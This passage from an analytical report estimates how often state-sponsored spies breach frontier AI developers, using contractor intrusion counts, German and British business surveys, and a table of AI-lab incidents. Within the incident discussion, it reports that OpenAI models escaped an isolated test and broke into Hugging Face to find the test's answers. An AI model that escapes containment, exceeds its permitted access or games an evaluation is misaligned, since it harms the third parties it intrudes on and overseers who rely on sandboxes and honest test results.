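| FBI | 79 | 12 months | 9 | 0.11 |
| Voluntary programme | 9 | Up to 12 months | 10, including 2 suspected | About 1.1 |
| Contractors' own answers | 11 | About 6 months | 11, one possibly after the period | About 2 |

The FBI's count is the most suitable for a base rate because the committee chose the 79 firms for their TRANSCOM contracts, not because hackers had breached them. Nine intrusions in 79 firm-years is a rate of 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 22%.

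The chance that a given contractor had at least one such intrusion could be lower if some firms had more than one. The FBI notified 16 of the 79 firms about 20 events, with four firms having two events each. The nine successful APT intrusions affected five firms if all four of those firms had two, or nine firms if each intrusion hit a different firm. The yearly probability is therefore between 6% and 11%.

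The voluntary programme's count is much higher, with six of nine members breached in a year. Firms were more likely to join if they held sensitive data, expected attacks and had staff who could detect them. All six were also among the 16 that the FBI notified, so the programme's members do seem to have been targeted more often. Better detection may account for the rest of the difference, but the centre could not match its cases to the FBI's, and nine firms is a small sample.

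Eight of the 11 contractors said they knew of no intrusions, though the committee pointed out that they might have had some they had not detected. One technical support firm reported 24 of the 32 intrusions of all kinds.

### Why the command missed most of the intrusions

TRANSCOM had required contractors to report intrusions since 2010. The requirement covered more than 80 companies by late 2012, but the command had received only two reports under it by August 2013. The FBI knew of nine successful APT intrusions, and TRANSCOM knew of one of them.

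An analyst using TRANSCOM's records would have calculated a breach rate of 1.3%, compared with 11% from the FBI's records of the same firms in the same year. The probability that TRANSCOM recorded a breach was one in nine, even though it had a contractual right to be told.

The committee found several reasons for this. The clause covered only systems that held or carried Pentagon data at the time. None of the contractors that discussed it with the committee interpreted it as TRANSCOM had intended. The firm with 24 intrusions had no duty to report them, because its contract included the clause only as an option and TRANSCOM had not exercised it. Another firm took between four and nearly seven months to report intrusions to the voluntary programme. Some victims also could not tell who had attacked them. One said the technical evidence from its four intrusions was not enough to tell whether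 an APT was responsible. The Pentagon later told the committee that all four were APT intrusions.

These findings are a reason to distrust the chip firms' low rate. The contractor rate is about 23 times the chip firms' rate when only NXP is counted, but most of that gap may come from how investigators learned of the intrusions. The chip count includes only intrusions that companies, journalists or security researchers made public. If public reports also capture only one in nine intrusions at chip firms, the true rate would be about 4.5% with NXP alone and 9% with ASML included. This is only a rough guide to how much a public search might miss, because the fraction could be quite different for chip firms, many of which are listed companies with duties to their shareholders.

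### Contractors' reports to the Pentagon today

The Pentagon now has a broader rule that applies to most of its contracts. *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, a set of August 2026 slides by Terry Kalka, explains the rule. Kalka directs the Cyber Crime Center office that handles contractors' incident reports. A contractor must report an incident that affects protected defence information, a system that holds it, or the firm's ability to carry out critical work for the military. The first report is due within 72 hours of discovery. The firm must also preserve the affected computer media for 90 days in case the Pentagon wants to examine them.

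The reporting deadline for defence contractors starts when they discover an intrusion, so the rule doesn't reveal intrusions they haven't found. It also doesn't cover the theft of purely commercial data from a system with no defence role. An AI developer with a Pentagon contract might have to report that spies stole files for that project, but not that they stole the training code for its consumer products.

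These reports could provide the best espionage record for any industry, but the Pentagon does not publish the total. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DC3 Annual Report 2025*, published in April 2026, counts the centre's 1,296 threat reports and 170,503 technical indicators of attacks, but not incidents at contractors. The number of threat reports cannot be used as a count of incidents, because one incident can lead to several reports and some reports draw on government intelligence or public research. *How Many DIB Cyber Incidents Go Unreported* (2026), by Redspin, a company that sells security services to contractors, also says that no public tally exists.

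The centre's quarterly summaries give percentages. In Smithers' *Third Quarter 2025 DCISE Findings*, for example, ransomware appeared in 5% of that quarter's mandatory reports. Without the number of reports and the number of firms subject to the rule, such percentages can't be converted into a rate per firm, and the espionage shares in the DBIR have the same limitation.

Two Department of Defense notices give yearly totals for cyber incident reports, but these are estimates of how much paperwork the reporting will cause. American agencies have to produce such estimates before they collect information from the public. *DoD's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Activities Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022) estimated 42,500 reports a year from 8,500 organisations, and *DoD's Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) estimated 555 from 111. Both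 assume exactly five reports per organisation. A 77-fold fall in two years is much more likely to reflect a change in the estimate than a change in the number of attacks.

The notices also cover only voluntary reports, as the Department of Defense later explained, while mandatory reports fall under a separate collection. Dividing 555 by the roughly 1,300 companies now in the voluntary programme would give 0.43 reports per firm-year, but that figure would rest on a paperwork estimate and a self-selected group of firms, and would include incidents unrelated to espionage.

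Even a published total would be hard to compare over time. The voluntary programme had 98 members in December 2013 and now has about 13 times as many, so reports would have risen even if spying had not. But Kalka told an industry conference in March 2026 that attacks were growing in number and sophistication, and that AI was probably part of the reason, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD Cyber Crime Center official warns industry about AI-boosted cyberattack 'kill chain'* (2026). If he is right, a rate from 2012 and 2013 is too low for today's contractors.

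### How closely contractors resemble AI developers

Contractors hold government secrets and work under stricter security rules than AI developers, but the Senate inquiry suggests that the difference in rules matters less than it first appears. The strictest rules protect classified networks, and TRANSCOM's commander estimated that over 90% of the military's deployment and distribution transactions passed through unclassified systems. Many of those systems belonged to private companies, which also used them for ordinary business. In that respect, they resemble an AI developer's network more than a weapons laboratory's.

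The committee worried that China wanted a foothold in airlines and shipping lines so that it could disrupt American troop movements in a war. An intruder with that aim has little interest in a company's inventions and may pick a firm with no valuable secrets. Some of the intrusions were closer to what an AI developer fears. Between 2008 and 2010, for example, the Chinese military took emails, documents, passwords and source code from one TRANSCOM contractor. But the published counts do not separate such thefts from attempts to gain a foothold.

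The technical support firms are probably the best match among the 79. The 16 companies that the FBI notified were eight of these firms, six airlines and two shipping companies. The committee did not publish how many of the 79 were technical support firms, so their share of the victims cannot be converted into a rate. About 40% of them were notified that year if they made up a quarter of the list, or about 14% if they made up three-quarters.

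## Use surveys that ask a sample of firms about espionage

The Senate committee could turn the FBI's count of intrusions into a rate because its list of 79 contractors included those with no known intrusion. A random-sample survey gives a rate for a whole economy. Researchers draw firms at random from a register, ask each one whether anyone has spied on it, and divide the number that say yes by the number that answer. The denominator includes firms with nothing to report, which the DBIR and IRIS leave out. A survey can also count attacks that the victims never made public.

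### The German panel

The most useful survey for this purpose is the Establishment Panel, run by Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of the federal employment agency. Each year it questions about 15,000 establishments (single workplaces, such as an office or a factory) of every size and in every sector, mainly to study the labour market. In 2023 it included questions on espionage, and *Nine percent of businesses fall victim to espionage* (Glitz, Kohaut and Möller, 2025) reports the results.

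The questionnaire asked about the previous five years and listed five kinds of event: digital theft of sensitive data, physical theft of things such as documents or samples, eavesdropping, a hacker attack on IT systems, and anything else. For each kind, respondents could tick "suspicion", "attack" or both, and they gave the year of the latest attack. They could also tick a box to say that nothing had happened.

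Of the establishments surveyed, 8.9% reported an attack and 7.3% reported a suspected attack. Some reported both, so 12.0% reported at least one of the two. Glitz and colleagues call the attacks "confirmed", but only the respondents themselves confirmed them. Respondents could also report attacks that had failed.

About 70% of the establishments that had taken part before responded, but only about 11% of those approached for the first time did. A low response rate matters most when the decision to answer depends on what the survey measures. That is less of a worry here than in a survey about security, because a firm deciding whether to answer questions about its workforce probably isn't thinking about espionage.

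### From five years to one

If *P* is the share of establishments with at least one attack in five years, then

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/5)

In the information and communication sector, *P* is 15.5%, so 84.5% of establishments reported no attack in five years. The fifth root of 0.845 is 0.967, so the chance of an attack each year is 3.3%. The table shows the results of the same conversion for other groups.

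| Establishments | Reported an attack in five years | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| Information and communication | 15.5% | 3.3% |
| Transport and warehousing | 14.0% | 3.0% |
| Economic, scientific and freelance services | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Manufacturing | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| 1 to 9 employees | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| 10 to 49 employees | 10.9% | 2.3% |
| 50 to 99 employees | 17.5% | 3.8% |
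| 100 to 199 employees | 16.2% | 3.5% |
| 200 or more employees | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| With research and development | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Without research and development | 8.3% | 1.7% |

The conversion assumes that every establishment in a group has the same chance of an attack in every year, whatever happened to it the year before. Real attacks are probably more concentrated. In the extreme case, spies attack the same 15.5% of information firms every year and no others, so the yearly probability is 15.5%. Whenever some firms are more exposed than others, the group's average yearly probability is higher than the formula gives.

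The rate may also have changed during the five years. If it rose by 30% a year, the same 15.5% would imply a yearly probability of 1.8% at the start and 5.2% at the end. A planner would want the later figure. The reported share would also be too low if respondents left out older attacks, either because they forgot them or because they did not work at the firm five years earlier.

Researchers could check this using the question about the date of the latest attack, since the IAB makes the panel's data available to them. If the rate were a constant 3.3%, the dates would be spread almost evenly over the five years. A cluster in the last year or two would suggest that the rate was rising, that some firms were attacked repeatedly, or that respondents had forgotten older attacks.

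Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, especially for single sectors. If 300 (an invented figure) of the 15,000 establishments were in information and communication, the 95% confidence interval for the 15.5% would run from about 11% to 20%, equivalent to 2.4% to 4.3% a year. This does not allow for the survey's weighting.

### Whether the attacks were espionage

Many of the attacks reported in the panel were probably not state-sponsored thefts of data. Hacker attacks on IT systems were the most common kind, reported by 5.5% of all establishments. Glitz and colleagues accept that some respondents may have included ransomware. Transport and warehousing firms have few secrets that a foreign government would want, so the high figure for that sector suggests that respondents counted ransomware or ordinary theft.

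Digital theft of sensitive data is the closest match to the target event. Only 1.9% of establishments reported it, or about 0.4% a year. If the same share of attacked establishments had data stolen this way in information and communication as in other sectors, that sector's yearly probability would be about 0.7% instead of 3.3%.

Even that figure includes thefts by competitors, criminals and employees. The questionnaire had no question about who was responsible, so an analyst has to take the share committed by governments from another survey.

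### Bitkom's much higher figures

Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, surveys about 1,000 firms a year by telephone. It asks managers responsible for security whether theft, industrial espionage or sabotage has affected their firm in the past 12 months. *Economic Security 2025* (Wintergerst, 2025), a presentation by Bitkom's president, reports that 87% said it had in the 2025 survey and another 10% suspected it. *Wirtschaftsschutz 2026* (Bitkom, 2026) reports 67% and 29% for the next survey.

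Bitkom's results differ from the IAB's partly because Bitkom asks a broader question. A stolen laptop counts, and 26% of firms in the 2026 survey were sure that they had had computer or telecoms equipment stolen. Bitkom also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees or less than €1 million in revenue.

These differences do not explain the whole gap between the Bitkom and IAB results. In 2026, 30% of Bitkom's firms were sure that someone had digitally stolen business data from them within the past year. Among the IAB's largest establishments, only 19.9% reported an attack of any kind in five years. Firms that have had trouble may be more willing to talk to an interviewer about security, and Glitz and colleagues do not rule out this kind of selection bias in Bitkom's survey.

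In a 2017 survey by the security consultancy Corporate Trust, 29.1% of 356 firms reported espionage or other information leaks over three years. Glitz and colleagues say their results are closer to that survey's, but the two surveys cover different periods. Assuming a constant rate, Corporate Trust's figure is 10.8% a year, about six times the IAB's overall figure. Corporate Trust excluded the smallest firms, but even for establishments with 200 or more employees, the IAB's yearly figure is only 4.3%.

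The IAB's figures are the better guide to how common attacks are, because its sample is about 15 times as large and firms did not sign up to discuss security. Bitkom's survey is still useful because Bitkom asked affected firms who was responsible. The next table shows the share of these firms that attributed at least one incident to a foreign intelligence service, and the result of multiplying it by the share of firms that were sure an incident had happened.

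| Year | Firms sure they were affected | Affected firms naming foreign intelligence | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 72% | 7% | 5% |
| 2024 | 81% | 20% | 16% |
| 2025 | 87% | 28% | 24% |
| 2026 | 67% | 37% | 25% |

Bitkom emphasised that, among firms sure that something had happened to them, the share naming foreign intelligence rose from 28% to 37% between 2025 and 2026. But the share of all firms naming foreign intelligence hardly changed. The first percentage rose mainly because fewer firms were sure that anything had happened to them. The DBIR's espionage shares change in the same way when other breaches enter or leave the data.

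The attributions are doubtful. If they were all correct, foreign intelligence services would have stolen from, spied on or sabotaged a quarter of German firms with ten or more employees in a single year. American military contractors are more obvious targets, yet the FBI knew of successful intrusions among them at a rate of only 11% a year. Nearly all of Bitkom's affected firms (667 of 671) had some information about who attacked them or from where, most often from their own log files. Log files are weak evidence of who sponsored an attack, since a careful intruder connects through other people's computers. The share of firms blaming competitors also fell from 22% to 9% in one year, and it is hard to believe that competitors' behaviour changed that much.

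Some of the rise since 2024 may come from better information. Among firms that had learned something about the attacker or the origin, the share that did so with help from the authorities rose from 24% in 2024 to 50% in 2026. An intelligence agency can recognise a foreign service's methods in an attack that the company could not attribute. If agencies are now telling more victims who attacked them, attributions would increase even if spying did not.

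Multiplying the IAB's 3.3% for information and communication by Bitkom's share for foreign intelligence gives 0.2% a year with the 2023 share, which fits the IAB's period best, and 1.2% with the 2026 share. Both estimates are rough because Bitkom's share covers stolen laptops and sabotage as well as espionage. The higher estimate also depends on a recent change in attribution that nobody has fully explained.

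### The British survey

The UK government's yearly survey has a strong design, but it cannot separate spying from other breaches and attacks. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026) covered a random sample of 2,112 businesses, interviewed between August and December 2025. Of these, 43% had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. The share was 63% among information and communication firms and 54% among professional, scientific and technical firms.

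Most of these events were minor. The survey counts failed attempts, and 38% of businesses had received phishing messages or had staff who reached fraudulent websites. About half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing, and the median cost of the most disruptive event was zero. Only 1% of all businesses, and 3% of those with 250 or more employees, reported that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to their files or networks.

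That 3% is the figure nearest to the target event, but it is based on about five of the 155 large businesses in the sample and includes intruders of every kind. It is closer to the IAB's 4.3% for large establishments than to any figure in Bitkom's survey. This modestly supports the IAB's estimate, though the two surveys' questions differ.

Earlier questionnaires asked about the source of an attack and whether it was intentional. The government removed both questions before the late 2019 survey, according to the question list in DSIT's technical report, so the latest results separate victims by sector but not by attacker. According to the same report, the response rate was 13% after adjusting for unusable and ineligible contacts, and firms with serious incidents may be less willing to take part.

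### Applying the rates to an AI developer

All three surveys miss attacks that the victim did not notice. This matters more for espionage than for ransomware, because ransomware attackers reveal the attack to demand payment. In Bitkom's 2026 survey, 59% of firms that had suffered damage from a cyberattack blamed poor detection of incidents. NXP, with far more resources than most of these firms, had intruders in its network for over two years. A survey during that time would probably have counted NXP as not breached.

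The unit is also wrong for a large company with many sites. As with a conglomerate's divisions, an attack on at least one site is more likely than an attack on any given site. But the sites usually share a network, so one intrusion can affect them all, and a branch manager may never hear about an attack that head office dealt with. The British survey interviews whole enterprises for this reason. An AI developer that concentrates its research at one headquarters is probably best compared with a single large establishment.

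Location and timing limit the comparison further. The IAB's answers cover roughly 2018 to 2023 and come from German workplaces. Few of those workplaces had anything as valuable to a foreign government as the models that developers in California now train, so spies probably target those developers much more often. German firms may also face different intelligence services, or the same ones with different priorities.

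The surveys are more useful for ranking sectors than for estimating the rate itself. If firms in different sectors notice a similar fraction of attacks and interpret the question similarly, errors in detection and interpretation cancel when an analyst compares the sectors. In both the German and the British results, information firms rank above professional and scientific firms, which rank above manufacturers (the British manufacturing category also includes utilities). This supports using the information sector as the main comparison, although combining Verizon's 2026 figures with IRIS puts manufacturing slightly ahead.

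Information firms may be better at noticing attacks. If they noticed 60% of attacks and professional firms noticed 38%, that difference alone would produce the gap between the two groups in the German panel. The same problem affects comparisons by firm size. DSIT suggests that small businesses may report fewer attacks partly because they monitor their systems less.

In the German results, research and development makes the largest difference of any feature to the probability of an attack. Establishments that do research have about 2.6 times the average yearly probability, compared with 2.4 times for those with 200 or more employees and 1.8 times for those in information and communication. A two-digit industry code does not record whether a firm does research, so an analyst who relies on the code alone misses a feature that is more informative than industry.

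An AI developer has all three features. Multiplying the factors gives about 11 times the average, or 20% a year, but this counts the same effect more than once, because establishments that do research tend to be larger. Using research alone gives 4.8%. The right figure for a large research establishment in the information sector is probably between the two. Someone with access to the panel could calculate it directly if enough such establishments took part. It would still be the probability of any reported attack, regardless of who carried it out or whether it succeeded.

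Attackers also often hit departments other than research. Among affected establishments, 41.8% said the attack had hit the IT department, 32.7% named management, and only 3.8% named research and development. Few German establishments have a research department, but even among affected establishments that do research, only 13.4% named it. An analyst estimating the rate of intrusions into a developer's research systems should therefore not assume that the high overall rate at research firms consists mostly of attacks on research.

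## Count the AI developers' own incidents

Frontier AI developers can also serve as their own reference class. Their record is short, but an analyst who uses it doesn't have to argue that a chipmaker or a German research firm is similar enough to an AI developer.

The table covers the best-documented cases from 2022 to late 2026, including one failed attempt and one break-in at a neighbouring company. The last column shows whether each case counts as the target event defined earlier, in which a state-sponsored group obtains data belonging to the developer.

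| Incident | Date | Attacker | What the attacker reached | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | May 2022 to April 2023 | An employee | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and supercomputer software | Doubtful |
| Internal forum, OpenAI | Early 2023 | A hacker, in OpenAI's view a private individual | Staff discussions of AI technology | No, if OpenAI was right |
| SweetSpecter emails, OpenAI | 2024 | A suspected China-based group | Nothing | No |
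| Mixpanel, an OpenAI supplier | November 2025 | Not named | Names, email addresses and rough locations of some users | Only if a government was behind it |
| Axios software library, OpenAI | March 2026 | A North Korean group | A process with access to a signing certificate | Doubtful |
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic | April 2026 | A group that included a contractor | Use of a restricted model | No |
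| TanStack software library, OpenAI | May 2026 | A hacking group called TeamPCP | Two staff devices and some credentials | Only if TeamPCP worked for a government |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | OpenAI's own models, during a test | Internal datasets and credentials | No |

### Judging each case

How to classify the 2023 forum intrusion depends on OpenAI's own judgement. The hacker copied details from staff discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a republished New York Times report. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* adds that executives did not inform federal law enforcement because they believed the hacker had no known connection to a foreign government. Federal investigators were the people most likely to show that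 this belief was wrong.

The legal classification of the Google case changed within a year. Ding, a software engineer, uploaded the files to his personal cloud account while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that prosecutors had not proved he intentionally colluded with that government.

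Hess (2026) reported in October, in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, that the US government had sanctioned organisations tied to Ding. Ding is appealing against his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

An analyst doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt and might still suspect a government link, because Ding had applied for a state-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai. But even the jury's verdict required only that he meant his theft to benefit the government or knew that it would, not that he worked for it. He also had access to the files as an employee, so the case belongs in a separate count of insider thefts. Someone coding the case for the DBIR could still reasonably record an espionage motive, because that code includes competitive advantage.

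The incident closest to a state-sponsored intrusion came through Axios, a free software library that programmers use to send web requests. On 31 March 2026, attackers published a version containing malware, and an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran it, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The process had access to a certificate that identifies Mac applications as OpenAI's. The company concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it as a precaution. Google linked the attack to a North Korean group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), published by the news outlet Axios, which is unrelated to the library. Microsoft also blamed North Korean hackers, according to CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI*.

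If the group worked for its government, this was a state-sponsored intrusion, because the group's code ran inside OpenAI's systems without permission. But it counts as the target event only if the attacker also obtained data, and OpenAI found no evidence of that.

Six weeks later, a similar attack did take data. Malware in packages from TanStack, another open-source project, infected two OpenAI employees' devices and copied some credentials from the company's code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The two devices did not yet have the protective settings the company had begun rolling out after the Axios attack. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* names TeamPCP as the attacker. If the North Korean group had carried out this attack instead of the earlier one, the developers' record would contain one clear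 case of a breach by spies.

Two other incidents came through suppliers or contractors. In one, an intruder copied data about OpenAI's users from Mixpanel, which analysed web traffic for the company. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says this was not a breach of OpenAI's own systems. The incident still belongs in OpenAI's record under the rule that a breach counts against the firm whose data the intruder took.

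A group gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) reported that one member was a contractor and that the group guessed where to find the model from information other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what appears to be the same access path and adds that nobody took model weights or customer data.

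Failed attempts do not count, although they show that foreign groups are trying. Fortune (2024) reported that SweetSpecter posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to OpenAI's staff, but the company's defences stopped it. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) described a China-aligned group that impersonated an Anthropic employee, but the group was trying to steal the passwords of AI policy experts.

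*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that people using false identities have sought jobs there. It also mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. Before counting the device, an analyst would need to know that a government planted it and that it picked up something, and would have to decide whether eavesdropping counts as access to a firm's systems.

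An analyst could reasonably have suspected a government of the Hugging Face break-in and miscoded it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The disclosure reported that an autonomous AI agent had entered the company's systems and moved between several of them over a weekend. The company did not yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. Hugging Face would be outside the class in any case, because it does not train the most capable models.

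### How the count changes

Suppose an analyst chooses five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the four years from 2023 to 2026, counting 2026 as a full year. That gives 20 firm-years. The number of events depends on the counting rule.

| What counts | Cases | Number | Per firm-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed theft of data by a state-sponsored group | None | 0 | 0 |
| Access by a state-sponsored group, even without theft | Axios | 1 | 0.05 |
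| The same, plus insider thefts with a possible state link | Axios, Ding | 2 | 0.10 |
| Any unauthorised access or theft, including through suppliers | Forum, Ding, Mixpanel, Axios, Mythos Preview, TanStack | 6 | 0.30 |

These are minimum counts. Four of the six incidents in the last row involved OpenAI, perhaps partly because it publishes detailed accounts of even minor incidents, as it did for three of those four. A thorough count would require searching filings, court records and local news as closely for Meta and xAI as for OpenAI.

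The list of firms matters as much as the counting rule. An analyst could use the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This would drop xAI and add Microsoft, which disclosed in January 2024 that a Russian state-sponsored group had taken emails from the accounts of some senior leaders. The strictest count would then rise from zero to one, unless the analyst included only thefts from Microsoft's AI staff.

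Shifting the period also changes the result. A count from 2022 to 2025 would include all of Ding's uploads and leave out the Axios attack, which is the only case in the second row.

### What 20 firm-years can show

Under the strictest counting rule, the five developers had no events in 20 firm-years. Zero is not a credible estimate of the true rate, because a firm with a real risk of intrusion can easily go several years without one. It is more useful to ask how high the true rate could be and still result in no events over that period.

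Suppose each developer has the same chance *p* of an event every year. Its chance of getting through one year without an event is 1 − *p*. If the firm-years are independent, the chance of getting through all 20 is that number multiplied by itself 20 times:

chance of a clean record = (1 − *p*)^20

| Yearly probability of an event | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
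| 14% | 5% |
| 20% | 1% |

The conventional 5% threshold gives a 95% upper limit of 13.9% a year, or about 14%. If the true rate were 14% or more, five developers would have a four-year record this clean at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 14%.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. When there have been no events, the analyst divides three by the number of firm-years, and 3 ÷ 20 is 15%. The rule uses three because, for small *p*, the chance of a clean record over *n* firm-years is close to e^(−*pn*), which is almost exactly 5%, the cutoff that sets the limit, when *pn* equals 3. Bringing the limit down to 1% would take 300 clean firm-years, or 60 years for five developers.

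An upper limit is not a best estimate, and a risk model usually needs one. Analysts can get one from a prior, which is a distribution that sets out how plausible each possible rate is before they look at the record. The Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, is a standard choice for people who want the prior to contribute as little as possible. In practice it adds half an event and half a clean firm-year to the data:

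estimated yearly probability = (events + 0.5) ÷ (firm-years + 1)

With no events in 20 firm-years, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 21, or about 2.4%. With one event, it is 1.5 ÷ 21, or about 7.1%.

The prior gives each rate *p* a weight proportional to *p*^(−1/2) × (1 − *p*)^(−1/2). The chance of seeing *x* events in *n* firm-years is proportional to *p*^*x* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*). Multiplying the two gives the updated distribution, and the formula is its average, (*x* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 1).

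With no events, the updated distribution has a median rate of about 1.1%. The mean is higher, at 2.4%, because the distribution has a long tail of higher rates, with about 5% of the probability above 9%.

The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of prior. An older alternative to the Jeffreys prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, which amounts to adding one event and one clean firm-year. It gives 1 ÷ 22, or 4.5%, nearly twice the Jeffreys figure. Counting the Axios attack has a larger effect, because it triples the Jeffreys estimate.

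The next table shows how the results change with the amount of data.

| Firms and years | Firm-years | Upper limit with no events | Jeffreys estimate, no events | Jeffreys estimate, one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, four years | 8 | 31% | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| Five developers, four years | 20 | 14% | 2.4% | 7.1% |
| Six Frontier Model Forum members, four years | 24 | 12% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
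| Five developers, ten years | 50 | 6% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

An upper limit of 14% rules out very few of the rates found in other classes of firms. Even if the true rate were 11%, as the FBI's figures implied for American military contractors, the chance of seeing no events in 20 firm-years would be about one in ten.

### Intrusions that nobody found or disclosed

A developer with no publicly known breaches may have been breached without noticing or without disclosing it. OpenAI, for example, told its staff about the forum intrusion in April 2023, but the public learned of it from the press in July 2024. The developers may also be unable to stop the best government hackers. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that security assessments put both companies at or below the third of RAND's five security levels. That level is meant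 to hold off criminals but not a highly capable state. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its measures were insufficient against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

The objection is right about the true rate, but the count still limits how high the rate of detected and disclosed intrusions can be. Five developers have gone four years without confirming a state-sponsored theft. If each had a 30% chance of confirming one in any given year, the chance of such a record would be less than one in a thousand.

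The true breach rate is the disclosed rate divided by the probability that a breach becomes public. If half of all breaches become public, the upper limit of 14% becomes about 28%. If only one in nine does, as with TRANSCOM's contractors, the limit rises above 100% and no longer constrains the estimate. At that disclosure rate, spies could have breached all five developers once every year, and there would still be about a one in ten chance that none of the breaches became public.

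Recent years should count for less because disclosure takes time. Suppose that only half of the detected intrusions from 2025 and 2026 have become public so far, while all the earlier ones have. The ten firm-years from those two years then count as about five, which reduces the total to 15 and raises the upper limit to 18%.

The developers may know more about their own incidents than the public does. Meserole told Congress that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum had signed an agreement to privately share information about threats and vulnerabilities. If they also shared confirmed intrusions, the forum could publish a combined total like the one Reynolds and colleagues compiled for 25 other firms.

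### Firms that share suppliers

The calculations so far assume that one developer's chance of being breached is unrelated to another's, which isn't true of attacks on shared software. The Axios attack affected many organisations, including OpenAI, and programmers download the library over 100 million times a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. The campaign behind the TanStack attack compromised more than 170 software packages the same day. OpenAI wrote afterwards that attackers increasingly target shared software and programming tools instead of any single company.

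If malware in one library had reached all five developers on the same day, a simple count would give five events in 20 firm-years, or 25% a year. But like Chimera's attacks on chip firms, these would be closer to one event than to five.

Dependence between developers also makes a clean record weaker evidence. In the extreme case, either all five developers suffer an event in a given year or none does. Four clean years then count as four independent observations instead of 20, and the 95% upper limit rises from 14% to 53%.

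The truth is presumably somewhere between full independence and that extreme. Survey statisticians use a formula for such cases:

effective firm-years = firm-years ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of firms observed each year, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two firms' events, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. With five firms and an invented correlation of 0.25, the 20 firm-years carry as much information as about 10 independent ones. The upper limit is then about 26%, and the Jeffreys estimate with no events is 4.5%. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI developers, but they rely on the same cloud companies and open-source code, which suggests it is well above zero.

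Breaches at different developers can share a supplier, which makes the rate harder to estimate but doesn't make any one developer safer. A poisoned software library does Anthropic as much harm whether or not OpenAI downloads it on the same day. One practical solution is to count direct attacks per firm-year and supplier attacks per calendar year, then estimate how likely each supplier attack is to reach the developer. That estimate can draw on the developer's own list of software and vendors, since the developer knows these far better than it knows what foreign spies intend.

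## When an espionage share gives a lower bound

The AI developers' own record puts an upper limit on the rate of disclosed intrusions, but a record with no confirmed thefts can't show that the rate is above zero. A lower limit is also useful to planners, because a security measure worth its cost at the lowest plausible rate is also worth it at any higher rate. Suppose an espionage breach would cost a developer $1 billion and a measure would prevent half of such breaches. At a rate of 0.4% a year, the measure would save $2 million a year on average. A planner who knew that the true rate was at least 0.4% could approve any price below $2 million a year without estimating the rate more exactly.

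The usual calculation, which multiplies a sector's yearly breach probability by its espionage share, may not give a lower bound. Breach records presumably miss many successful espionage breaches because spies hide their work, and this makes the product too low. But the records also miss other breaches, and the more of those they miss, the higher the espionage share becomes.

### What the records guarantee

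Let *E* be the true yearly rate of espionage breaches per firm in a sector, and *C* the true rate of all other breaches. Let *e* be the chance that an espionage breach enters a dataset with its motive coded, and *c* the same chance for any other breach. These are the two recording probabilities. For each firm-year, the dataset gains *eE* espionage breaches and *cC* others, so

recorded espionage share = *eE* ÷ (*eE* + *cC*)

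recorded breach rate = *eE* + *cC*

Multiplying the two gives *eE*. Because *e* is a probability, *eE* can't be more than *E*, so the product is a lower bound on the true espionage rate whatever the two recording probabilities are. The analyst doesn't really need the share, because *eE* is the number of recorded espionage breaches divided by the number of firm-years.

The guarantee fails when the breach rate comes from another source. If that outside rate is *B*, the product of *B* and the share is at or below *E* only when

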